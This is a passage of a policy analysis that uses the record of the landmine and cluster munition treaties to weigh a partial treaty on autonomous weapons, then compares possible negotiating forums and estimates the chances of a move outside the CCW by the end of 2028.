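The evidence on production is better. More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines, and Amnesty International USA counted 41 that had stopped. Many of those 41 had joined the Mine Ban Treaty, so the fall is mostly evidence about members. *Landmine Monitor 2025* (Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, 2025) lists 12 non-members that still make the mines or have not promised to stop, but only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be actively producing or developing them.

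Some states that have not joined a treaty also endorse its norm in public. In December 2025, 138 states, including 25 that had not joined the cluster munitions treaty, voted for a General Assembly resolution supporting it, according to Handicap International's *Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026). Only Russia and the United States voted against. It was the first American vote against the resolution since the series began in 2015, which suggests that the United States had until then been under some political pressure not to oppose the ban. That pressure was weak, given that the United States had been sending cluster munitions to Ukraine since 2023.

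### What academic studies add

Adam Bower's *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) examines two treaties that several major powers declined to join, the mine ban and the statute of the International Criminal Court. Bower used case studies to trace how governments changed and justified their policies, and concluded that the mine ban had altered what even non-members regarded as acceptable. This method can show that officials felt they had to answer to the treaty's standard, but is less able to show what they would have done without it. Bower also finished the book before the war in Ukraine made mines valuable again to European armies.

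James Morrow's statistical study in the *American Political Science Review* (2007) is less encouraging. Morrow coded how well states obeyed the laws of war in twentieth-century conflicts between states, on nine subjects that included chemical weapons, bombing and prisoners. States tended to match their opponents' conduct, and did so more closely when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty. Ratification was associated with better conduct by democracies but made little difference for other governments. Morrow was not studying bans on new weapons, and states that ratify may differ in other ways from those that don't. Still, the results suggest that a treaty has less effect in a war when only one side has joined it.

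### Allies, investors and suppliers

In July 2023, President Biden decided to send cluster munitions to Ukraine. Britain, Canada and Spain, American allies that belong to the treaty banning these weapons, publicly distanced themselves from the decision. The United States went on to make at least seven transfers by October 2024, according to a summary of the 2025 Cluster Munition Monitor in Particle.news' *New Monitor Report Finds Over 1,200 Civilian Casualties From Cluster Munitions*. Article 21 of the treaty limits this kind of pressure from allies, because it lets members take part in military operations with non-members that might use the weapons. This concession made it easier for American allies to join.

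Investment bans seem to have had some effect for a while. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, ended production in 2016 and blamed weak orders and the political climate. In 2020 Israel announced that its last known manufacturer had also stopped. But Mines Action Canada (2026), summarising the 2026 Cluster Munition Monitor, reports that Israel has resumed production under a three-year contract with the US Department of Defense. One large government order was enough to restart production, and treaty members' investment laws could not prevent a sale between two countries outside the treaty. The United States may have needed to buy from Israel because it had lost some capacity of its own, which would be an effect of the earlier closures.

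The trade in cluster munitions has narrowed but not stopped. At least 15 countries once supplied them to 60 or more others, according to Handicap International. Since the treaty took effect in 2010, monitors know of no member that has transferred them except for purposes the treaty allows. But Russia has used North Korean cluster munitions in Ukraine. Eighteen countries, all outside the treaty, still produce the weapons or reserve the right to, and the 2026 Monitor found evidence of new production in nine of them, including China, India, Israel and Russia.

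A planned arms transfer may soon show more clearly whether the treaty affects supply chains. In August 2026 the State Department notified Congress of a plan to move nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Turkey to Ukraine through Turkish, Bulgarian and American companies. Bulgaria is a member of the treaty. If it stopped its company from taking part and the shipment failed or took much longer, that would be good evidence that members can obstruct outsiders. If the shipment went ahead unchanged, that would suggest they can't, even when part of the transaction runs through their territory.

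### Courts and military lawyers

Courts have condemned some uses of these weapons without relying on the treaty bans. In 2007, a year before states adopted the cluster munitions treaty, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Milan Martić, a Croatian Serb leader, over 1995 rocket attacks that scattered bomblets across Zagreb. The tribunal applied the general rules protecting civilians. In a 2005 study of customary law, the unwritten rules that bind all states, the ICRC found that armies must take particular care with landmines, but it did not find that the 1997 ban had become binding on non-members.

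The treaty has had more influence on American policy. In 2014 President Obama limited the use of anti-personnel mines to Korea and banned their production, which Just Security reported made official an informal practice dating from 1997. President Trump dropped the limit on use, and President Biden restored it in 2022. According to the Stimson Center, the United States also pledged to work towards joining the treaty and not to help other countries do what it prohibits, except in connection with Korea. Officials plainly had the treaty in mind when they made these policies, but nothing obliged their successors to keep them.

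### How quickly the restraint weakened

In November and December 2024, little more than two years after Biden set his 2022 policy, the United States made the first exceptions to it by announcing two transfers of anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, despite the export ban in place since 1992. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, rescinded the 2022 policy on 2 December 2025. The new interim policy of the Department of War (2025) sets no geographic limits and lets regional military commanders authorise the mines in major or exceptional operations. It still forbids mines that cannot destroy and deactivate themselves, whereas the Mine Ban Treaty bans all anti-personnel mines.

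Members next to Russia have gone further and left the treaties. Lithuania's withdrawal from the cluster munitions treaty took effect on 6 March 2025, the first by any state. Handicap International (2025) dates the withdrawals from the landmine treaty to 27 December 2025 for Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, 10 January 2026 for Finland and 20 February 2026 for Poland. Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reports that Finland and Poland plan to make millions of anti-personnel mines. All five countries had joined the landmine treaty while Russia stayed outside it. According to ICDS (2026), an Estonian defence institute, they began to reconsider after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

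Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because the landmine treaty does not let a state at war withdraw. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty's operation. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reported that the other members rejected the suspension that December. They expressed only "regret" about the five withdrawals, a response that New Zealand and four Latin American countries considered too weak. Landmine Monitor has found increasing signs that Ukraine uses anti-personnel mines, but does not know on what scale.

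These cases strengthen the original objection. An outsider's war led members to take back a weapon they had given up, whereas supporters had hoped that members would influence outsiders. A treaty on autonomous weapons could face the same problem sooner, since Russia and Ukraine are already fighting with large numbers of drones.

The damage has been limited so far. Dominican Republic Post's *Global landmine casualties hit a five-year high, driven by Myanmar, Syria* (2026) reports that the landmine treaty had 166 members in 2025 and has 162 now, after five countries left and Lebanon joined. The five that left are all near Russia. Ninety-four members have destroyed more than 55 million mines in total. Monitors have not confirmed any use of cluster munitions since 2008 by a member of the treaty that bans them.

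Most of the recent harm has occurred in countries outside the treaties. In 2025 monitors recorded 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and unexploded ordnance. Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined the landmine treaty, accounted for about half, according to Associated Press figures in The New Indian Express' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Cluster munition attacks killed or injured 946 people that year, all in Myanmar and Ukraine, which have not joined the cluster munitions treaty. This pattern could be because the treaties restrained their members, or because the countries most likely to use the weapons declined to join.

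### How far the comparison carries over

Stigma depends on identifying who used which weapon. In the Iranian case, four munitions experts identified the mines from photographs, and the United States was the only party to the war known to have the system that drops them. Experts might identify a drone's model from its wreckage just as quickly but be unable to tell whether a person or the drone had selected the target. Monitors have trouble confirming the use even of weapons that leave physical evidence. According to The National (2026), they could not verify reports that Israel or the United States used cluster munitions in Iran in 2026.

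Investigators would have other clues. A drone with no radio or cable link to an operator must have navigated itself for at least the end of its flight, and a recovered processor might contain target-recognition software. Suppose, for illustration, that investigators could prove autonomous targeting in 5% of the attacks that used it. If the cases were independent, an army that made ten such attacks would have a 40% chance of being exposed at least once, and one that made fifty would have a 92% chance. Large-scale use would therefore be hard to keep secret, but a government could dismiss a single proven case among fifty attacks as a malfunction.

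It would also be less clear which weapons the stigma applied to. The mine ban covers a whole class of weapon, whereas most proposals for autonomous weapons would prohibit some and regulate the rest. Autonomous weapons that target people would be the easiest to stigmatise because a ban on them would be closest to the mine ban.

Trade controls are less effective on goods that also have civilian uses. Landmine fuses have few other uses, but the cameras, processors and image-recognition software in an autonomous drone also go into farm machinery and delivery drones. Treaty members could hardly ban exports of these components, so they would have to consider what each buyer intended to do with them. But companies with many civilian customers may care more about their reputation than arms manufacturers do. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over fully autonomous weapons suggests that some suppliers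 would resist having their products used in such weapons even without a treaty.

Autonomous weapons differ from mines most in their military value. Even mines, which the United States had largely done without for decades, became attractive again once governments expected a large war. Hegseth's memo calls them a "force multiplier" that saves soldiers and ammunition. Autonomous weapons offer the same savings and can also keep working when jamming cuts the link to an operator. If the prospect of war led states outside the mine ban treaty to give up their restraint on mines, they would probably show less restraint with weapons they value more.

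### Whether it helps to act early

Supporters can answer that mines and cluster munitions were hard to eliminate because armies already had so many. Those stocks also made it easy to resume using or supplying the weapons. The United States had made no anti-personnel mines since 1997, but it could send some to Ukraine in 2024 because it had kept a stockpile, which stood at just over 3 million in 2014. Finland had destroyed its operational stock, so it now has to acquire new mines. *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines threatens to reverse decades* (Overton, 2026) describes a plan to obtain a million. A ban adopted before stocks exist avoids the cost of destroying them and makes a reversal slower.

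This works less well for software. An army with thousands of remotely piloted drones might make them autonomous with an update, without building any new weapons. A treaty could not create the delay that Finland faces unless it restricted the drones themselves, which almost nobody proposes. Early rules could still influence things that take years to change, such as how engineers design the controls, how armies train operators and what commanders expect to be able to do. The case for acting early is therefore good, but it depends more on habits and institutions than on the absence of stocks.

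### A strong treaty for some or a weak one for all

The alternative is a weaker instrument that all the major powers accept, and mines offer a test of this as well. After dropping the voluntary near-ban of 2022, the Department of War still promised to follow the CCW's amended mines protocol of 1996, which the United States had accepted and which stops short of a ban. The department will scatter anti-personnel mines from a distance only if they self-destruct, self-deactivate and can be found with ordinary detectors. It will also record minefields and deal with them after the fighting. The policy goes beyond the protocol by requiring all activated mines to self-destruct within 30 days.

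The protocol may have survived because it required little that American forces did not already want to do. Russia has also joined it, and Landmine Monitor reports that Russia has used anti-personnel mines extensively in Ukraine since 2022. Much of that use might not violate the protocol.

A strong treaty prevents more harm than a weak instrument if *ma* + (1 − *m*)*b* > *w*. Here *m* is the share of future harm that the strong treaty's members would have caused without it, *a* is the proportion by which the treaty reduces the harm they cause, and *b* is the proportion by which it reduces the harm outsiders cause. The weak instrument reduces the harm from both groups by a proportion *w*.

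Suppose that a treaty's members would have caused 20% of the harm without it, and that it cuts the harm they cause by 80% and the harm outsiders cause by 5%. Total harm then falls by 20%, so a weak universal instrument would have to cut it by more than that to do better. If members would have caused only 5% of the harm, the universal instrument would have to beat a cut of only about 9%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why it matters which countries join. A treaty without the United States and Russia could still do a lot of good if it attracted dozens of future buyers of autonomous drones, including countries likely to fight wars, but it would do very little if it attracted only countries with no plans to use the weapons.

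The record on mines and cluster munitions suggests that *a* can be high away from a threatening neighbour, and that *b* is low in a major war. For autonomous weapons, *b* would probably be lower still. Nobody can estimate *w* until there is a text, but the expert group's draft gives little reason for optimism. The mines protocol contains requirements that engineers can test, such as self-destruction and detectability. In September 2026 the expert group removed the closest equivalents, reliability and predictability, from its draft. An instrument that only restates existing law might reduce harm by clarifying that law, but probably not by much.

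The evidence therefore favours a strong partial treaty over the kind of universal instrument the CCW now seems likely to produce, mainly because of the partial treaty's effect on its own members. A universal instrument would be better if the United States and Russia accepted even a few measurable limits, such as a cap on how long a weapon may search for targets. States could also have both, as they do for landmines.

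## Where a treaty could be negotiated now and who would lead it

Supporters who want a strong treaty without the main military powers need a forum that can adopt one and a government to run the talks. Suitable forums exist, but reportedly no government had offered to host or lead negotiations outside the CCW as of early December 2026.

*An Agenda for Action* (2022), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, concluded that states could negotiate a treaty either through an independent process, as they had for mines and cluster munitions, or through the UN General Assembly. Both options remain. Supporters can now use the expert group's set of elements as a first draft, and the Assembly has dealt with the subject every year since 2023. However, the United States has gone from voting for the Assembly's resolutions to voting against them, and five European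 countries have left the mine treaty, one of the report's main models.

Before the November conference, SIPRI (2025), a Swedish peace research institute, wrote that states would have to extend, adapt or replace their existing arrangements at the end of 2026. The CCW's parties extended them. States can still negotiate in other forums, because the new mandate doesn't prevent it.

| | Stay in the CCW | General Assembly conference | Talks hosted by a government |
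|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The expert group, under its new mandate | Any UN member that submits a draft resolution | One government, by invitation |
| Majority needed to start | None now, but consensus at every later step | A majority in the First Committee and at most two thirds in the Assembly | None |
| Who sets the rules | The parties, by consensus | The Assembly, or the conference itself | The host and its partners, then the participants |
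| Who pays | The parties | All UN members, through the UN budget | The host and other donors |
| Earliest start | 1 March 2027 | Probably spring 2028 | About three months after an invitation |

### Staying in the CCW until 2028

The expert group will begin work in March 2027 without any further decision on its mandate. The parties pay for its meetings in shares based on the UN's scale of contributions. In 2017 they had to cancel what would have been the group's first session because of unpaid contributions, so arrears can delay the work even if nobody objects to it.

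The 2028 deadline could easily slip. In 2024, Stop Killer Robots noted that states had committed to completing the set of elements "preferably before the end of 2025", but the group didn't finish until September 2026.

Governments have also been reluctant to run the meetings. The Eastern European states gave up their turn to nominate the president of the 2026 Review Conference, and the turn passed to the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. Reaching Critical Will attributed the difficulty of finding a president to procedural disputes at earlier meetings. The eventual president was from Switzerland, which belongs to neither group.

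A binding protocol in 2028 would require both Russia and the United States to change their positions. Americans elect a new president on 7 November 2028, around when the CCW's parties usually hold their annual meeting, and the winner takes office in January 2029. That would give supporters a reason to extend the talks again. But the Biden administration also opposed a binding treaty, even though it voted for the Assembly's resolutions. The United States might therefore become more willing to talk under a new president but not accept a treaty, and Russia could still object.

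### A conference convened by the General Assembly

One or more UN members would start by submitting a draft resolution that sets the aim, dates and place of a negotiating conference. The First Committee can approve it by a simple majority. In the full Assembly, opponents could argue that the resolution is an "important question", which under the UN Charter requires two thirds of the members voting.

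Supporters could probably meet either threshold. If the same states voted as on resolution L.37, the draft would still have a two-thirds majority even if 51 of the resolution's 163 supporters switched to voting no. Some governments that voted for L.37 would oppose a conference outside the CCW or abstain, but it seems unlikely that 51 would vote no.

The harder choice is how the conference would make decisions. In 2009 the United States made consensus a condition of its support for talks on an arms trade treaty, and the Assembly accepted. If supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty accepted the same condition, any one of 193 states could block the treaty, as any party can in the CCW. The resolution that launched the nuclear ban talks instead required them to follow the Assembly's rules, which allow voting, unless the conference agreed otherwise.

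The money for negotiations would come from the UN's regular budget. The Secretariat would estimate the cost, the General Assembly's budget committee would examine it, and the Assembly would have to approve the spending by a two-thirds majority. The budget committee tries to work by consensus, which gives opponents another chance to delay the talks. In December 2016, the United States reportedly objected to funding the nuclear ban conference before giving way. It pays the largest share of the budget, and the UN is already short of cash, partly because large contributors pay late. Still, a few weeks of meetings would be a very small part of UN spending.

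The First Committee has finished its work for 2026, and L.37 asks the CCW to negotiate. The next regular opportunity to propose a separate negotiating conference is October 2027. If the Assembly approved one that December and talks opened about three months later, as they did on nuclear weapons, delegates could meet in spring 2028. The Assembly could also take up a draft treaty directly at any time, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty in April 2013. But sponsors who did this in early 2027 would have to explain why they had not given the CCW's new mandate a chance.

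A UN General Assembly conference would admit the 67 UN members that have not joined the CCW. Its rules could also apply to police and border guards, whereas the CCW covers only armed conflict.

### The consultations in New York

The Assembly has already held one meeting of its own on autonomous weapons. Its December 2024 resolution led to informal consultations in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025. According to Human Rights Watch, 96 countries attended. Delegates discussed human rights, ethics and security as well as the law of war, but did not negotiate a text or take decisions.

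States outside the CCW could take part in the consultations, and opponents had no decision to veto. The consultations could become the first step towards an Assembly conference if a resolution extended them from two days to several weeks and then called for a draft. As of early December 2026, no plans for another round in 2027 had been reported.

### Talks hosted by a willing government

A foreign minister can start this process by inviting other governments to a meeting on a fixed date. The host and a few partners, usually called the core group, then ask governments to sign a declaration that sets a deadline, and they revise a draft treaty between meetings, as happened with mines and cluster munitions. The participants adopt the rules of procedure for the final conference, so a government that stays away has no influence over those rules.

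The host pays for its meetings and often looks for other donors. In the cluster munitions process, donors also paid for travel by delegates from poorer countries. The first meeting took place in Oslo about three months after Norway's offer, so an invitation in January 2027 could lead to talks that spring.

Several governments have experience organising international meetings on autonomous weapons. Costa Rica hosted a conference in February 2023 at which 32 Latin American and Caribbean states called for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument, and Luxembourg held another that April, according to the ICRC. Austria hosted 144 states in Vienna in April 2024. None of these meetings negotiated a treaty, but they gave the hosts a list of interested governments.

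The main risk of a hosted meeting is low attendance. In the UN General Assembly, a hesitant government can vote for a resolution along with more than 150 others, whereas at a hosted meeting it would have to send a delegation and endorse a declaration that the United States opposes. An early meeting with 40 states could make support look weaker than the Assembly's votes suggest, though Norway's cluster munitions process started with only 49.

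### Two tracks at once

Supporters could also open talks outside the CCW while still attending its expert group in Geneva. States did this with cluster munitions, and the outside talks helped persuade the United States to ask for negotiations in the CCW. Similar talks on autonomous weapons could put the same kind of pressure on opponents now.

Holding talks outside the CCW alongside those in the expert group would also have drawbacks. Many small countries have one or two diplomats in Geneva for all disarmament questions, and they could not follow both sets of talks closely. Russia might use the outside talks as a reason to block the expert group's agenda. Negotiators working on a strong text elsewhere might also stop defending the weaker CCW text, even though that text could end up as the standard for the countries with the most weapons.

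In a milder version, the CCW would keep drafting while New York consultations dealt with subjects the CCW leaves out, such as use by police. France and Germany could probably accept this, because it would not challenge the CCW as the place for negotiations, but it would do little to speed up a treaty.

### What governments have said

Austria has come closest to offering to lead treaty negotiations. On 23 September 2026, its foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, told a forum in New York that Austria "stands ready to work with all states willing" to move to negotiations, the Future of Life Institute reported. But in the same speech she asked the CCW to start those negotiations in November, and she did not mention another forum, host or date. Austria could still follow its pledge with an invitation to negotiate.

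Mexico's representative at the forum, Eduardo Sanchez, wanted to ensure "that there will be a legally binding instrument", again without saying where it should be negotiated. Nigeria's defence minister, Christopher Musa, called for effective rules that also assured states that restraint would not harm their security. The Philippines co-sponsored the event. These statements show a commitment to rules, but a government could make all of them and still refuse to move negotiations out of the CCW.

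Brazil, Ireland and New Zealand put their effort into the seven-country proposal, which likewise called for talks in the CCW. Belgium, another of the seven, warned that a failed conference would damage confidence in the convention, but it did not threaten to leave.

Norway has changed its position the most. In July 2022 it joined the Netherlands, Germany and four other states in a paper that promoted the CCW as the only place to discuss autonomous weapons, according to Article 36's *Continued CCW failure makes an alternative process on autonomous weapons more likely* (2022). By October 2026 it was asking for a strong mandate to negotiate prohibitions. That is a large change in substance, but Norway was still making the request to the CCW.

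In den Bosch, the expert group's chair, told Le Poidevin in March 2026 that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty elsewhere if the Review Conference failed to agree. He described this as a risk, and as chair he had an interest in warning delegations about the consequences of failure.

After the conference, officials mostly defended the result or urged quick work under the new mandate. Nakamitsu wanted work on regulation to begin immediately, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report published by KSL. Løvold favours a separate process and would have had good reason to mention an offer to host one, but reported none in an article published later that day. A government may have made a little-noticed offer since then, but other participants would need to hear of it before they could join.

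### What campaigners have said

Campaigners have been much more willing to leave the CCW. According to Løvold, Grete Herlofson, who leads the Norwegian Red Cross, said a few days before the conference that she doubted Russia and the United States would accept any legal limits in the CCW, and she called on Norway and others to prepare a parallel process. The Norwegian Red Cross is independent of the Norwegian government, so her call is not evidence of the government's plans.

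After the conference, Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people must now pursue rules "elsewhere". Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, told him that the outcome "calls into question the viability of the current negotiating framework".

The larger organisations were less specific about where to negotiate. Late in 2025, Stop Killer Robots wrote that the goal of a treaty was "ultimately more important than the forum" and that states should consider all their options. After the conference, its director, Nicole van Rooijen, warned that delay endangered civilians, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute criticised the CCW's consensus principle for producing "an empty agreement". As Løvold quotes them, neither asked governments to begin talks in a particular forum.

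The ICRC still wants binding rules. Its support would matter a great deal to a new process because it has legal expertise and governments trust it to be neutral. It may hesitate to back a forum that Russia and the United States reject, because it needs their cooperation to work in war zones. But it took part in the talks on mines and cluster munitions despite the same difficulty.

### Who could lead

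Austria is the most plausible leader. It has introduced resolutions on autonomous weapons in the Assembly since 2023 and hosted the largest conference on the subject, and its foreign minister is personally involved. It is outside NATO, so it has fewer military ties to the United States than Norway does. But on the last night in Geneva, Austria was among the countries that softened their positions, which suggests it was not planning an immediate break.

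Norway has money, experience and an influential Red Cross society urging it to act. But it borders Russia and relies on American forces for its defence. Its neighbour Finland has just left the mine treaty because of the Russian threat, so a Norwegian government that led a campaign against another weapon could expect criticism at home. Norway would find it easier to fund talks that another country hosted.

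A group without African members would be weaker, and Nigeria could help fill that gap. It hosted the September forum at its UN mission and sent its defence minister, whereas most governments leave the subject to diplomats. Brazil and Mexico would give the group two large Latin American members, though Brazil's fear of leaving Geneva with nothing suggests it still values an agreement with the major powers.

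Supporters will also lose their most prominent advocate inside the UN when Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026. The next secretary-general may not want to begin by confronting Russia and the United States over a treaty.

### The case for waiting

The CCW's parties have only just adopted a new mandate, which runs until 2028. A government that left before the first session would look as if it had agreed in bad faith. It would also give up the small chance that the expert group produces a binding text that the main military powers support. If the group fails, supporters of a treaty could cite a clear failure when they invite others to a new forum.

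The states in the middle are a stronger reason to wait. Britain, France and Germany prefer the CCW, and many smaller governments follow them or the EU. If talks began in 2027, these states could cite the work in Geneva as a reason to stay away, and the United States might also press some of them to do so. A treaty without them would be less useful because they have significant armies and arms industries.

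However, armies are adopting these weapons while diplomats talk. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) and ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) both say autonomous weapons are already in use, and the first names Ukraine. Independent confirmation is still scarce, but preparations are easier to document. According to Stanciuc, the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026. Once armed forces have built units, budgets and tactics around these weapons, defence ministries in the middle states will probably resist a treaty more strongly.

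Treaties also take time to enter into force after states adopt them. The mine treaty took about a year and a half, the cluster munitions treaty over two years, and the nuclear ban three and a half. If separate talks started in early 2029 and lasted a year, the resulting treaty would probably not bind any state before mid-2031.

Whether to start a separate treaty now or wait for the CCW depends on the CCW's chance of success and on how much waiting would strengthen the separate treaty. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a separate treaty does one unit of good a year, that a binding CCW protocol would do two, and that the CCW has a 3% chance of adopting one in 2028. Over 20 years, ignoring negotiating time, starting the separate treaty now yields 20 units. Waiting two years, and starting it only if the CCW fails, yields 0.97 × 18 + 0.03 × 36, or about 18.5. In this example, the CCW's chance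 of success is too small to justify the delay. But if waiting attracted enough additional members to make the separate treaty about 8% more effective, the two options would be equally good.

The decision depends mostly on whether the middle states will be easier or harder to recruit in 2028. A clear failure in the CCW would make them more willing to join, but two more years of autonomous weapons deployment would make them less so. Supporters would lose less by waiting if they prepared now. A core group could agree on a draft, find a host and raise money during 2027, then issue invitations as soon as the CCW talks failed. These preparations would also make their threat to leave more credible during the talks.

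### The most likely route by the end of 2028

Treaty supporters have predicted a move away from the CCW before. When the 2021 Review Conference failed, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots saw new hope for treaty negotiations in 2022. Amnesty International UK called on committed states to lead a process outside the CCW, and Fortune (2021) reported that some campaigners saw the failure as the best opportunity in years. Five years later, no such negotiations had begun.

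Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for events that have not yet happened, gives a starting estimate. After five years without a breakaway, it puts the chance of one in the next two years at 25%. Two things raise the chance: supporters now have a draft text and more allies than in 2021, and the CCW will probably disappoint them again at the end of the period. But they accepted the new mandate, and no country offered to host negotiations at the conference, the stage at which Canada and Norway had made their offers.

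These considerations support the following rough estimates for 31 December 2028:

- **About 65%:** the CCW is still the only body with a mandate to produce a text, probably with informal meetings in New York or regional capitals alongside it.
- **About 20%:** a government has issued a dated invitation to negotiate a free-standing treaty.
- **About 15%:** the Assembly has voted to convene a negotiating conference.

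In either of the last two cases, the CCW would probably continue too, creating two tracks. The first estimate includes the chance that the CCW itself adopts a binding protocol by then, which is probably below 5%.

The hosted route is slightly more likely than the Assembly route, partly because of timing. The First Committee votes in October, and the CCW's parties usually hold their annual meeting in November. Supporters who waited for the CCW to fail in November 2028 would be too late for that year's First Committee vote, but a host could announce talks the same day.

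| Date | Event | Sign of a move outside the CCW | Sign that supporters will wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | The Assembly votes on L.37 | Members add dates for talks in New York | They adopt the text unchanged |
| 1–5 March 2027 | The expert group's first session | Russia blocks the agenda and supporters meet separately | The group starts work on a draft |
| 30 August–3 September 2027 | The group's second session | Supporters present their own treaty text | They keep negotiating over the group's draft |
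| October 2027 | The First Committee | A resolution proposes a negotiating conference | Another resolution urges the CCW to act |
| November 2027, if the parties keep their usual schedule | The CCW's annual meeting | The parties cannot agree on meetings for 2028 | They schedule more sessions |
| November 2028, on the same assumption | The CCW decides on the instrument | A government invites others to separate talks | Supporters accept an extension |

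The October 2027 resolution will probably be the most informative of these before 2028, because supporters can submit it without anyone's permission. If they again ask only the CCW to negotiate, the chance of an Assembly conference by the end of 2028 would fall to perhaps 5%. An invitation with a set date from Austria, Norway or another government would be stronger evidence than any resolution, and it could come at any time.
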